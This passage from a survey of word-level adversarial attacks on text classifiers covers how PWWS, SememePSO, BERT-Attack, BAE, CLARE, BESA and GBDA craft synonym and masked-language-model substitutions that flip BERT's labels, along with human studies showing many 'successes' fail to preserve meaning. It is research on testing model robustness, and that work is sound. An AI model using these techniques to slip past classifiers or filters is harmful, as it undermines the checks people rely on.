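Ren and colleagues tested PWWS on convolutional networks and LSTMs, but not on BERT. The attack cut a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB from 86.55% to 5.50% by replacing 3.81% of the words. Ranking words by saliency alone cut accuracy to a similar level, 9.64%, but replaced 14.38% of the words. PWWS was much weaker on AG News, where a convolutional network's accuracy fell from 90.56% to 56.72% even with 16.76% of the words replaced. Maheshwary and colleagues later ran PWWS against BERT on IMDB, where it succeeded 97.5% of the time with an average of 1,584 queries.

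Some PWWS examples need only one change. Replacing "funny" with "laughable" in "this movie was funny as hell" changed the classifier's label from positive to negative. But "laughable" is usually an insult, so the new label was partly justified. In another review, the only change was to put a "7" into the reviewer's rating of "1/10". Readers still correctly classified 93% of the altered IMDB reviews that PWWS had produced against the convolutional network, compared with 98% of the originals.

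### SememePSO: more candidates and a wider search

WordNet has few synonyms for most words and none for many. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) instead used HowNet, a database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes. Their attack, SememePSO, lets one word replace another if they have the same part of speech and at least one sense of the first has the same sememes as a sense of the second. This gave 11 to 14 candidates per word, compared with three or four from WordNet.

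The attack searches using particle swarm optimisation, which keeps 60 altered versions of the text (the "particles") and runs for up to 20 rounds. Each particle starts as the original with one random word replaced. Its score is the probability the target model assigns to the wrong label. The attack records the best version each particle has reached and the best the whole swarm has reached, and particles copy words from both.

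Each word position in a particle has a number called its velocity, v, which the attack updates every round:

v ← ωv + (1 − ω)(a + b)

Here a is 1 if the particle has the same word at that position as its own best version and −1 otherwise, and b is defined the same way for the swarm's best version. When a particle moves towards one of these versions, it copies the word at each position with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Over the run, ω and the chance that a particle moves towards its own best version both fall from 0.8 to 0.2, while the chance that it moves towards the swarm's best rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The particles therefore explore separately at first and gather around the best result later. Random replacements continue throughout, but become less likely as a text accumulates changes.

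SememePSO succeeded against BERT on 98.7% of IMDB reviews, 91.2% of short review sentences from the SST-2 dataset, and 78.9% of SNLI pairs. Zang and colleagues then changed one component at a time. On IMDB, replacing the swarm with a greedy search lowered success to 80.5%, while replacing HowNet with WordNet lowered it only to 96.2%. On SNLI, the greedy search lowered it to 66.3% and WordNet to 62.6%. A larger supply of candidates for each word helps more on SNLI because its sentences have so few words to replace compared with a long review.

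People gave the correct label to 90.0% of the original SST-2 sentences, but to only 72.0% of the altered sentences that had fooled BERT. More than a quarter of the apparent successes may therefore have changed the correct label. PWWS scored 66.5% in the same test, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The search also takes many queries. Maheshwary and colleagues counted an average of 81,351 per IMDB review for SememePSO against BERT, about 70 times as many as for TextFooler.

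### Search methods under equal rules

These attacks use different candidates, filters and search methods, so one cannot tell from their published success rates which search method is best. Yoo and colleagues therefore ran several search methods with the same candidates and filters. The table gives each method's success rate against BERT on Yelp, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Search method | Counter-fitted neighbours | WordNet | HowNet |
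|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by deletion (TextFooler) | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| PWWS ranking | 35.3% (259) | 58.2% (395) | 95.1% (1,300) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
| Beam search, eight versions kept | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

The source of candidate words affected attack success more than the search method did. With words ranked by deletion, switching from counter-fitted neighbours to HowNet raised the success rate from 33.7% to 91.9%, while replacing deletion ranking with particle swarm search never added more than about 21 percentage points. The strictness of the filters also matters. Yoo and colleagues set every similarity threshold at 0.9, whereas TextFooler's original, looser settings had fooled BERT on about 93% of the Yelp reviews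 it had classified correctly.

The researchers recommend a greedy search with word importance ranking for long texts or tight query limits, but prefer beam search for short texts. The genetic algorithm beat the wider beam search in only one of 15 comparisons and usually needed more queries.

The same experiments give a fairer comparison of BERT with an LSTM. On MR, with ranking by deletion and counter-fitted neighbours, the attack succeeded 17.0% of the time against BERT and 36.2% against the LSTM. With HowNet, the rates were 53.6% and 80.2%. BERT was harder to fool, but the two models differ in design as well as pretraining, so the gap cannot be attributed to pretraining alone.

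### Synonyms chosen without context

All three attacks look up candidates without considering context, so the candidates for a word with several meanings include synonyms for the wrong meaning. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Testify" is close to "show" in the sense of giving evidence, which is not the sense used in this sentence.

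Zang and colleagues compared the candidates for replacing "pie" in a sentence about a pie dish. A method based on counter-fitted embeddings produced "tart" and "cake", but also "shoemaker", presumably because a cobbler is both a dessert and a person who mends shoes. WordNet gave none. HowNet gave more than 60, including "ham", "popcorn" and "chocolate", which are different foods rather than synonyms. Swapping one food for another may not affect the sentiment of a review, but it could easily change the correct answer in SNLI.

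WordNet synonyms can be just as odd. When Ren and colleagues used them in simpler attacks for comparison, "makes no sense" became "makes no mother" and "love story" became "honey taradiddle". PWWS did not make these changes because it needed only one substitution in that review. But in Zang and colleagues' experiments, the same approach changed "this is the best oliver stone flick" to "this embody the respectable oliver stone flick". SememePSO replaced "best" with "bestest" instead, and changed "Full of dread" to "Ample of dread".

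The filters catch only some of these errors. Without its sentence check, TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "diction" in "their computer animated faces are very expressive". With the check, it chose "affective", which is an adjective but still the wrong word. A part-of-speech filter can also fail when a word can be two parts of speech. For example, "biking" became "motorcycle" in "A man with headphones is biking". TextAttack's version of TextFooler allows nouns and verbs to replace each other.

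Garg and Ramakrishnan give examples of sentences with several such replacements. TextFooler changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". In another review, "we had perfect service" became "we assumed faultless services". On one of their datasets, readers rated the original texts 4.26 out of 5 for naturalness and TextFooler's versions 3.17.

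## 2020 to 2021: masked language models supply the substitutes

The attacks of 2019 took their synonyms from fixed lists, so "shows the ransom money" could become "testify the ransom money". One possible repair is to keep the lists but use a language model to reject candidates that do not fit the sentence. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried this with TextFooler on AG News in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020), keeping only the best-fitting fifth of the candidates. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when a language model gives the wording a lower probability. The filter cut the perplexity of the altered texts from 331 to 145, compared with 63 for the original news items. But it also cut the attack's success rate from 56.1% to 23.1%, presumably because so few candidates remained.

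In 2020, several groups instead used a language model to propose the candidates in the first place.

### Why a gap-filling model can propose replacements

During pretraining, BERT assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each hidden position. Many words can follow "The restaurant service was", so BERT does best by spreading the probability over all the words that people tend to write there. This produces a ranked list of words that suit the grammar and topic of the text on both sides of the gap.

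However, this training does not teach the model to preserve meaning. "Excellent" and "terrible" both fit the gap in the restaurant review, and BERT may rank either one first. The attacks in this section differ in how they keep the candidates close in meaning to the original word.

### How BERT-Attack works

BERT-Attack is a score-based attack that uses the original, pretrained BERT to find replacements that fool a fine-tuned classifier. Like TextFooler, it begins with a word importance ranking, but it covers each word with a blank marker instead of deleting it. Li and colleagues define the importance of a word w in the text S as

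I(w) = o_y(S) − o_y(S with w blanked)

where o_y is the target model's logit for the correct label. This takes one query per word. The attack then tries to replace only the most important words. According to notes in TextAttack based on correspondence with the researchers, it could change up to 40% of the words on most datasets. The researchers described this limit as a way to avoid wasting queries on very hard texts.

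To find candidates, the attack runs the whole unmasked text through the pretrained BERT once. BERT makes predictions at every position, masked or not, and the attack takes the K most probable tokens at each. The researchers used K = 48.

BERT can suggest substitutes for a word that is still visible because some of the positions it had to predict in pretraining held a real word instead of a mask. That word was random half the time, so BERT could not learn simply to copy it. Its predictions draw on both the visible word and the context, so the highest-ranked alternatives tend to be related to the original word.

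Li and colleagues illustrate the benefit of leaving the word visible with the sentence "I like the cat". If the attack hid "cat", BERT would have to predict from the remaining words alone, and "dog" would fit them just as well. Leaving the word visible also saves time, because hiding words one by one would require a separate run of BERT for each. However, the paper includes no experiment that isolates the effect of this choice.

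*Lexical substitution* is the task of finding replacements for a word in context. *A Comparative Study of Lexical Substitution Approaches* (2020) describes an earlier method that compromises between hiding and showing the word by randomly removing parts of the word's vector before BERT processes it. The method's developers had reported that plain BERT performed poorly at the task, but the study's experiments contradicted this.

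BERT-Attack next removes stop words from the candidates and, for sentiment tasks, uses synonym dictionaries to remove antonyms. It then replaces the ranked words one at a time, as TextFooler does, except that it stops at the first candidate that changes the label.

The search uses no part-of-speech tagger or sentence encoder. Li and colleagues applied the Universal Sentence Encoder only afterwards, to discard finished texts that were too different from their originals. The notes in TextAttack list similarity thresholds of 0.4 to 0.7 for datasets like IMDB but only 0 to 0.2 for datasets like MNLI. The lower thresholds would reject very few texts.

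### Words made of several pieces

When BERT splits a word into pieces, the attack must also combine the predictions for each piece into whole words. For "flightless", BERT predicts one list of pieces to replace "flight" and another to replace "less". If each list has K pieces, a word of t pieces has K^t combinations. With K = 48, that is 2,304 combinations for two pieces and 110,592 for three.

Many of these combinations are not real words, so the attack ranks them by perplexity:

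perplexity = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p_i)

where p_i is the probability that BERT gives to the i-th piece. Two pieces with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05 have a perplexity of 10, while two pieces with probabilities of 0.02 have a perplexity of 50. The attack keeps the K combinations with the lowest perplexity.

In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) criticise this step because the number of combinations grows exponentially. TextAttack warns users that its version of BERT-Attack is "super slow" and suggests a smaller K. With K = 10, a three-piece word has only 1,000 combinations.

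Software libraries do not always follow the published method here. In a 2024 copy of TextAttack, the code for *Word Swap by BERT-Masked LM* sorts the combinations by perplexity, but then does not use the sorted list and takes the first 48 combinations it built. For a two-piece word, nearly all of these have the same first piece. OpenAttack, another library, keeps four predictions per piece and scores at most 24 combinations, without the surrounding sentence. Results from either library may therefore differ from those of the original attack.

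### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels the invented review "A gentle story with wonderful performances" positive, with logits of 3.0 for "positive" and 0.4 for "negative". Blanking each word in turn gives these (also invented) scores:

| Word blanked | Logit for "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| gentle | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| performances | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| story | 2.9 | 0.1 |
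| A, with | 3.0 | 0.0 |

The attack runs the review through BERT and gets a list of candidates for every position. Say that the list for "wonderful" contains "great", "terrible", "remarkable" and "fine". The antonym filter removes "terrible", and the attack queries the classifier with the other three:

| Candidate | "Positive" | "Negative" |
|---|---|---|
| great | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| remarkable | 1.5 | 1.2 |
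| fine | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The label is still positive each time, so the attack keeps "remarkable" and moves on to "gentle". Replacing it with "simple" gives 1.4 and 1.3, so the label stays positive. "Quiet" gives 0.9 and 1.6, and the label becomes negative. The result is "A quiet story with remarkable performances". The attack took 12 queries: one for the original, six for the blanks and five for the candidates.

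Without the antonym filter, "terrible" might have changed the label straight away, but then "negative" could have been the right answer.

### Results against BERT

Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset. In the table, each pair of figures gives BERT-Attack first and TextFooler second.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
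| Fake news articles | 97.8% | 15.5% / 19.3% | 1.1% / 11.7% | 1,558 / 4,403 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 11.4% / 13.6% | 4.4% / 6.1% | 454 / 1,134 |
| Yelp | 95.6% | 5.1% / 6.6% | 4.1% / 12.8% | 273 / 743 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 10.6% / 12.5% | 15.4% / 22.0% | 213 / 357 |
| MNLI, first sentence | 85.1% | 11.9% / 25.3% | 7.9% / 26.5% | 44 / 152 |
| MNLI, second sentence | 85.1% | 7.9% / 9.6% | 8.8% / 15.2% | 19 / 78 |
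| SNLI, second sentence | 89.4% | 7.4% / 4.0% | 12.4% / 18.5% | 16 / 60 |

On reviews and news, BERT-Attack lowered accuracy only slightly more than TextFooler. Its main advantage was needing fewer changes and queries. It did worse than TextFooler on the short second sentences of SNLI. The researchers suggest that such texts give BERT too little context, and that an attack could combine BERT's predictions with ordinary synonym lists.

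The attack also worked on other models. It reduced accuracy on IMDB from 89.8% to 10.2% for an LSTM and from 98.2% to 12.4% for the larger BERT model.

In its developers' tests, BERT-Attack took 16.0 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 42.4 for TextFooler and 2,582 (about 43 minutes) for Alzantot's genetic algorithm. But when Yang, Liu and colleagues ran BERT-Attack and TextFooler in TextAttack for *BESA* (2021), BERT-Attack was slower, taking 19,154 seconds to attack BERT on 1,000 IMDB reviews, compared with 17,562 for TextFooler. The speed evidently depends on the implementation.

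Li and colleagues also tested how the order in which words are attacked affects the results. On MNLI, BERT's accuracy fell to 7.9% when the attack started with the most important words, 20.2% when the order was random, and 27.2% when it started with the least important words. Even starting with the least important words defeated the classifier on most texts, although the attack then changed 15.0% of the words, compared with 8.8% when it started with the most important ones.

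Replacing words that the tokenizer splits into several pieces made the attack slightly more effective. When the attack skipped these words, the model's accuracy under attack rose from 5.1% to 7.1% on Yelp and from 11.9% to 14.7% on the first sentences of MNLI. Skipping them saved less than two seconds per IMDB review.

Texts that fooled one model fooled others more often on MNLI than on IMDB. The researchers tested an LSTM and two sizes of BERT on IMDB reviews altered to fool one of the other models, and accuracy was between 71% and 87%. In the same kind of test on MNLI, accuracy was between 43% and 60%. An attacker without access to the target model would therefore have had limited success with long reviews. The MNLI result is harder to interpret because the alterations may have changed the correct answer for some sentence pairs.

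A human evaluation supports the same conclusion. Three people labelled a shuffled mix of 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets, and the majority decided each label. They also scored grammar, from 1 to 5, and preservation of meaning.

| Dataset | Texts | Accuracy of human labels | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Original | 0.91 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| IMDB | Altered | 0.85 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
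| MNLI | Original | 0.90 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| MNLI | Altered | 0.70 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

On IMDB, people's accuracy fell only from 0.91 to 0.85, while on MNLI it fell from 0.90 to 0.70. Li and colleagues explain that the two sentences in an MNLI pair often share words, so changing a shared word makes the relation hard to judge. The drop of 20 percentage points suggests that people could no longer recover the original answer for a substantial minority of the altered pairs, and in those cases the classifier's new answer may not be a mistake.

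The published examples vary in quality. Changing "story" to "plot" in a long negative review made the classifier label the review positive, which is clearly wrong. In another review, an attack changed "I highly recommend it" to "I inordinately recommend it", which is understandable but strange.

### BAE: hiding the word and inserting new ones

Garg and Ramakrishnan's BAE also appeared in 2020. It ranks words by the effect of deleting them, as TextFooler does, but masks each word before using BERT to predict replacements. Since BERT then has no information about the original word, BAE relies more on filters. It takes the top 50 predictions and rejects any that bring the sentence similarity below 0.8 or have a different part of speech from the original word.

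BAE can also insert words by placing a blank before or after an existing word and using BERT to fill it. Garg and Ramakrishnan tested four versions of the attack. The table shows BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences from two sources and on questions from the TREC dataset, which the classifier sorts by type.

| Attack | IMDB sentences | MR | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 85.3% | 97.6% |
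| TextFooler | 32.0% | 30.7% | 42.8% |
| BAE, replace | 46.0% | 44.1% | 37.2% |
| BAE, insert | 31.0% | 32.1% | 32.2% |
| BAE, replace or insert | 22.0% | 20.3% | 23.6% |
| BAE, replace and then insert | 16.0% | 19.2% | 20.2% |

These IMDB texts are not the full reviews that BERT-Attack used. They average 17.6 words, and the test set has only 100 of them.

With replacement alone, BAE was weaker than TextFooler against BERT on six of the seven datasets tested. The researchers suggest that words predicted by BERT may do little to mislead a classifier built from the same model. The attack was stronger when it could also insert words. For 24.3% of all test sentences in MR, replacement alone failed but replacement and insertion together succeeded. One successful attack produced "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", which BERT labelled negative.

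Inserted words leave the original ones in place, so automatic similarity scores stay high. But across three datasets, human readers gave the original sentiment to 84% to 85% of the texts that BAE altered by replacement alone and 79% to 84% of those in which it also inserted words, compared with 90% to 96% of unaltered texts. They also found the texts with insertions less natural, even though the Universal Sentence Encoder scored them as closer to the originals. Garg and Ramakrishnan conclude that the encoder is an unreliable measure of similarity in meaning.

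Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks*, found another way to show BERT the original word. Their attack gives BERT two copies of the text, one complete and one with the word masked. Given only the masked copy of "I love this movie", BERT might fill the gap with "hate", but adding the complete copy makes words like "love" more likely. The attack then uses counter-fitted embeddings to remove candidates that are not close to the original word.

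This attack cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 9.5% by changing 4.2% of the words. In one review, it changed "a portrait of grace" to "a sketch of beauty", whereas TextFooler produced "a spitting of grace". However, it needs a separate run of BERT for each word, and Maheshwary and colleagues acknowledge that some of its candidate substitutes are still not synonyms.

### CLARE: replace, insert and merge

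CLARE, the attack that Li, Zhang and colleagues presented alongside their TextFooler experiment, can replace a word, insert one anywhere, or merge two neighbouring words into one, for example "New York" into "York". In each case it puts a blank in the text and uses a masked language model to fill it, by default a smaller version of RoBERTa.

A candidate z has to satisfy two conditions:

p(z | text with blank) > k and Sim(original, altered) > ℓ

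The first condition keeps the text fluent and the second keeps it close to the original. Among the candidates that pass, CLARE picks the one that most lowers the target model's probability for the correct label. It does this for all three operations at every position and keeps the best operation at each. It then applies these edits one by one, most damaging first, until the model's prediction changes. BERT-Attack and BAE choose where to make a change before evaluating any candidates, whereas CLARE uses the candidates' effects to make that choice.

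The researchers removed individual parts of CLARE to measure how each part affected its results on AG News. They applied the same similarity check to all the attacks to make the comparison fairer.

| Attack on BERT | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331 | 0.69 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 91 | 0.71 |
| CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86 | 0.76 |
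| CLARE, replace only | 66.7% | 7.7% | 86 | 0.72 |
| CLARE, insert only | 68.1% | 7.2% | 93 | 0.74 |
| CLARE, merge only | 47.2% | 6.2% | 95 | 0.79 |
| CLARE without the similarity condition | 82.4% | 6.9% | 87 | 0.70 |
| CLARE without the fluency condition | 95.7% | 6.8% | 163 | 0.61 |

Most of CLARE's lead over BERT-Attack comes from using three operations, since with replacement alone it led by only about three percentage points. The fluency condition limited the attack far more than the similarity condition did. With 200 candidates drawn at random from the vocabulary instead of chosen by the language model, the attack succeeded almost every time, but the texts were much less fluent.

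The choice of masked language model made little difference to CLARE's success rate. With BERT as the model, CLARE succeeded 78.4% of the time but had to change 8.3% of the words. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest, much as Garg and Ramakrishnan do, that a model is less effective at attacking a classifier built from it.

Crowdworkers compared 300 pairs of news items, each with one version altered by CLARE and one by TextFooler. They judged CLARE's version closer in meaning to the original 56% of the time and TextFooler's 16%, and were undecided on the rest. They found CLARE's version more fluent 42% of the time and TextFooler's 9%. They assigned the correct category to 68% of CLARE's texts, 70% of TextFooler's and 71% of the originals.

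The category results are reassuring, but the comparison of meaning has a weakness. The crowdworkers had instructions to ignore differences in names and numbers, and both attacks often change names. In one baseball report, CLARE changed "LOS ANGELES" to "Milwaukee NEXT". Insertions can also alter the meaning. In an MNLI example, CLARE turned "nothing happened" into "nothing unexpected happened".

*A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) kept CLARE's three operations and its thresholds (k = 0.005 and ℓ = 0.7) but replaced its search method with beam search.

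### BESA: simulated annealing

Replacing words in a fixed ranked order can lead to unnecessary changes. Yang and colleagues observed cases where replacing the three top-ranked words together did not fool a classifier, but replacing only the first and third did. BESA therefore uses simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck.

BESA hides each word, collects BERT's predictions and filters them by part of speech and sentence similarity. It keeps one replacement per word, the one that lowers the correct label's probability most, and ranks the words by the size of that drop. The search then picks words at random from near the top of the ranking and tries to minimise

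y = P(correct label) + 0.01 × (number of words changed)

It accepts any change that lowers y. If a change raises y, it accepts the change with probability

p = exp(−(y_new − y) / T)

where T is the "temperature". In ordinary simulated annealing, T starts high and falls until the search rejects nearly all bad steps.

Yang and colleagues compared BESA with five earlier attacks on BERT. The table gives success rates, with the share of words changed in brackets.

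| Attack | IMDB | MR | Running time on MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 93.9% (10.1%) | 73.9% (20.9%) | 1,845 s |
| BERT-Attack | 84.7% (7.8%) | 63.2% (15.3%) | 3,381 s |
| BAE | 89.9% (4.8%) | 83.2% (14.4%) | 1,945 s |
| PWWS | 97.2% (5.2%) | 81.0% (14.7%) | 2,598 s |
| SememePSO | too slow | 92.4% (11.9%) | 53,699 s |
| BESA | 99.8% (2.7%) | 97.9% (11.0%) | 6,373 s |

BESA had the highest success rate and changed the fewest words. SememePSO came closest to BESA on MR, but it processed only 73 IMDB reviews in a week.

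The researchers credit simulated annealing for the improvement, but their published settings make this doubtful. The temperature T starts at 1,000, and the search ends when T drops to 50. Because y can rise by only about 1, p never falls below about 0.98, so the search accepts almost every bad step. Other differences may explain more of the improvement. BESA's similarity threshold is 0.5, looser than the 0.8 in Garg and Ramakrishnan's description of BAE, and BESA ranks words by the effect of their best replacement.

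The table also puts BERT-Attack behind TextFooler, the reverse of the result in the BERT-Attack paper. On SNLI, however, BERT-Attack succeeded 98.7% of the time and TextFooler 89.9%. In the CLARE experiments, BERT-Attack was ahead on AG News but behind on Yelp. Whether BERT-Attack succeeds more often than attacks based on synonym lists therefore depends on the dataset and settings, but it changed fewer words than TextFooler in nearly all of these tests.

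### GBDA: optimising a distribution over words

All the attacks above test candidates one at a time. GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), by Guo and colleagues, is a white-box attack that uses gradients to adjust every position at once. To make gradients usable on text, it allows mixtures of words during the search and returns to real words at the end.

For a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the attack keeps a table of scores, Θ, with n rows and V columns. A softmax turns each row into probabilities for the tokens that could stand at that position. At the start, the original token at each position has a score of 12 or 15 and all the others have 0. With BERT's vocabulary, this gives the original token a probability of about 84% or 99%, respectively.

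In each step, the attack draws a random mixture of tokens at every position i:

π_ij = exp((Θ_ij + g_ij)/T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_iv + g_iv)/T)

Here g is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, and T again controls the randomness. When T is close to 0, nearly all the weight falls on one token, as if the attack had drawn a single word. Higher values spread the weight more evenly across tokens. The target model receives the weighted average of the token vectors, for example 70% "film" and 30% "movie". Since this average varies smoothly with Θ, the attack can compute a gradient and use it to improve the whole table.

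It minimises the sum of three terms:

- a margin loss, max(z_y − z_other + κ, 0), where z_y is the logit for the correct label and z_other is the highest of the rest. This becomes zero once a wrong label leads by κ;
- the improbability of the text according to a language model that predicts each token from those before it, which encourages fluency;
- 1 minus BERTScore, a similarity measure that matches each original token with the most similar token in the new text, using vectors that depend on context.

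After 100 rounds, GBDA draws up to 100 real texts from the finished distribution and stops when one fools the model. It lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB. Each text took about 20 seconds.

The distribution can also be used in a hard-label attack on a different model. Guo and colleagues optimised it on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned for the same tasks, then tried up to 1,000 samples on BERT. This reduced BERT's accuracy to 8.8% on AG News, with an average of 107 queries, and to 8.5% on IMDB, with 116. For BERT-Attack, they list 10.6% and 11.4%, with 213 and 454 queries. These exactly match the figures in the BERT-Attack paper, where the classifiers had different clean accuracies, so the two attacks may not have been tested on the same models. GBDA's query counts also exclude the optimisation on GPT-2.

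Without the fluency term, the attack produced non-words such as "Thecom" and "accessrage". Adding the term made the texts readable, but they did not always keep the original meaning. One news item about Turkey's talks with the European Union ended up with "accession talks with Barcelona". In an MNLI pair about pesticide limits, the attack changed "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value". This removed the contradiction between the two sentences, so the classifier's new label was arguably correct.

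GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. It also needs a table of about 1.5 million entries for a text of 50 tokens. *SPARTA* (October 2025) still used it as a white-box baseline, adapting it to attack systems that locate objects in images from written instructions. Tuning GBDA's settings for that purpose took about 31 hours on 24 processors.

### Antonyms among the candidates

Li and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that BERT-Attack's candidates are sometimes antonyms of the original word or unrelated to it. They hope that better language models will produce closer substitutes.

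Their antonym filter applies only to sentiment tasks. In the software libraries, TextAttack's version of the attack has no antonym filter, and OpenAttack's is off by default. TextAttack checks sentence similarity, but its threshold of 0.2 is so low that almost any one-word change would pass. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example of "the food was good", where BERT may suggest replacing "good" with "bad". The new sentence is fluent and a sentiment classifier should label it negative, but an attack that accepts the substitution would count that correct label as a success.

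## From 2020: whether the altered texts keep their meaning

A swap of "good" for "bad" can count as a successful attack, so a high success rate may come from weak checks on meaning as well as from a weak model. From 2020, several groups asked people to judge the altered texts and found that invalid swaps were often counted as successes. How often depends on whether a text must keep its full meaning or only its correct label.

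### Asking readers directly

Morris and colleagues first separated four kinds of constraint that an attacker might put on an altered text. They illustrated each with a change that breaks it, using Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?":

- meaning, which "a winter's day" breaks;
- grammar, which "Shall I compares thee" breaks;
- overlap, a limit on how many characters change, which heavy misspelling breaks;
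- non-suspicion, meaning that readers should not suspect tampering, which "Am I gonna compare thee" breaks because Shakespeare never used "gonna".

The researchers then examined texts that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT and texts that Alzantot's genetic algorithm had altered to fool an LSTM. For each attack and dataset, they took a random sample of 100 altered texts that had fooled the model and collected ten ratings of each from paid online workers. The workers saw the original and the altered text side by side, with the differences highlighted. They rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm 2.70, both below the pass mark of 4 ("agree") that the researchers had set.

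The attacks had done better in earlier human checks, and the wording of the question may explain much of the difference. Raters in those checks often judged how similar two texts were, and two texts that share most of their words look similar even if the one changed word reverses the meaning. The new ratings were also noisy, since on average only about five of the ten workers chose the same answer for a given text.

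Some of the altered texts clearly don't keep their meaning. TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". In another review it changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and BERT's label went from negative to positive, which is arguably correct for the new wording.

A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic algorithm's. Many were errors that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". Workers asked to tell TextFooler's altered film-review sentences from real ones were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They mistook 43% of the altered sentences for real ones.

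### Raising the thresholds

Morris and colleagues next built TFAdjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler. It searches in the same way but rejects any change that adds a grammatical error, and its similarity thresholds are based on human judgements. Workers rated whether swapping one word for another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and the researchers used these ratings to set the minimum cosine similarity between word vectors at 0.9, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler's code. Keeping that threshold fixed, they generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds and chose 0.98, where workers on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. The 0.98 threshold applies to a BERT-based sentence encoder, so it is not directly comparable with TextFooler's threshold for the Universal Sentence Encoder.

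| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word threshold reduced the attack's success rate the most. When the researchers removed it and kept the other rules, the success rate on IMDB rose from 13.9% to 87.1%. Removing only the sentence threshold raised it to 45.0%, and removing only the grammar check raised it to 15.0%.

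### Looser rules, not a better search

Jin and colleagues reported higher success rates for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues did for their genetic algorithm. Morris and colleagues tested whether the search or the rules explained the difference by running both searches against BERT on 1,000 MR sentences, first with TextFooler's rules and then with the stricter ones. The table gives success rates, with queries per text in brackets.

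| Rules | TextFooler's greedy search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 91.1% (77) | 95.0% (3,226) |
| TFAdjusted | 10.6% (27) | 12.0% (4,432) |

In this experiment, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often under both sets of rules, by at most four percentage points, though it needed at least 40 times as many queries. Changing the rules changed the success rate by about 80 points, so TextFooler's lead must have come from its looser rules. TextFooler requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between a word and its substitute, which allows many more candidates than the genetic algorithm's limit, equivalent to a cosine of 0.75.

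### "BERT is Robust!"

Morris and colleagues had studied only one attack on BERT. Hauser, Meng and colleagues examined four in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), using AG News items and Yelp reviews of under 80 words. They asked workers about individual replacements instead of whole texts, because a reader comparing two long passages may skim over the changed words. For each attack, workers saw 100 replacements, each with a little of the surrounding text, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, with 5 meaning "somewhat agree".

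| Attack | Average rating | Replacements rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE came last even though it had the strictest sentence-similarity threshold of the four, which supports Garg and Ramakrishnan's own doubts about the sentence encoder.

Most attacks replace several words, so Hauser and colleagues needed a way to get from single replacements to whole texts. They called an attack valid if every replacement in it was valid, and estimated the share of valid attacks as

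P(valid) = Σ p(i) × qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that replace i words and q is the share of replacements that workers accepted. With q = 0.24, as for TextFooler, an attack that replaces one word has a 24% chance of being valid. With two words the chance is 5.8%, and with three it is 1.4%. Averaged over all the successful attacks, this gave about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. Hence the paper's headline finding that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

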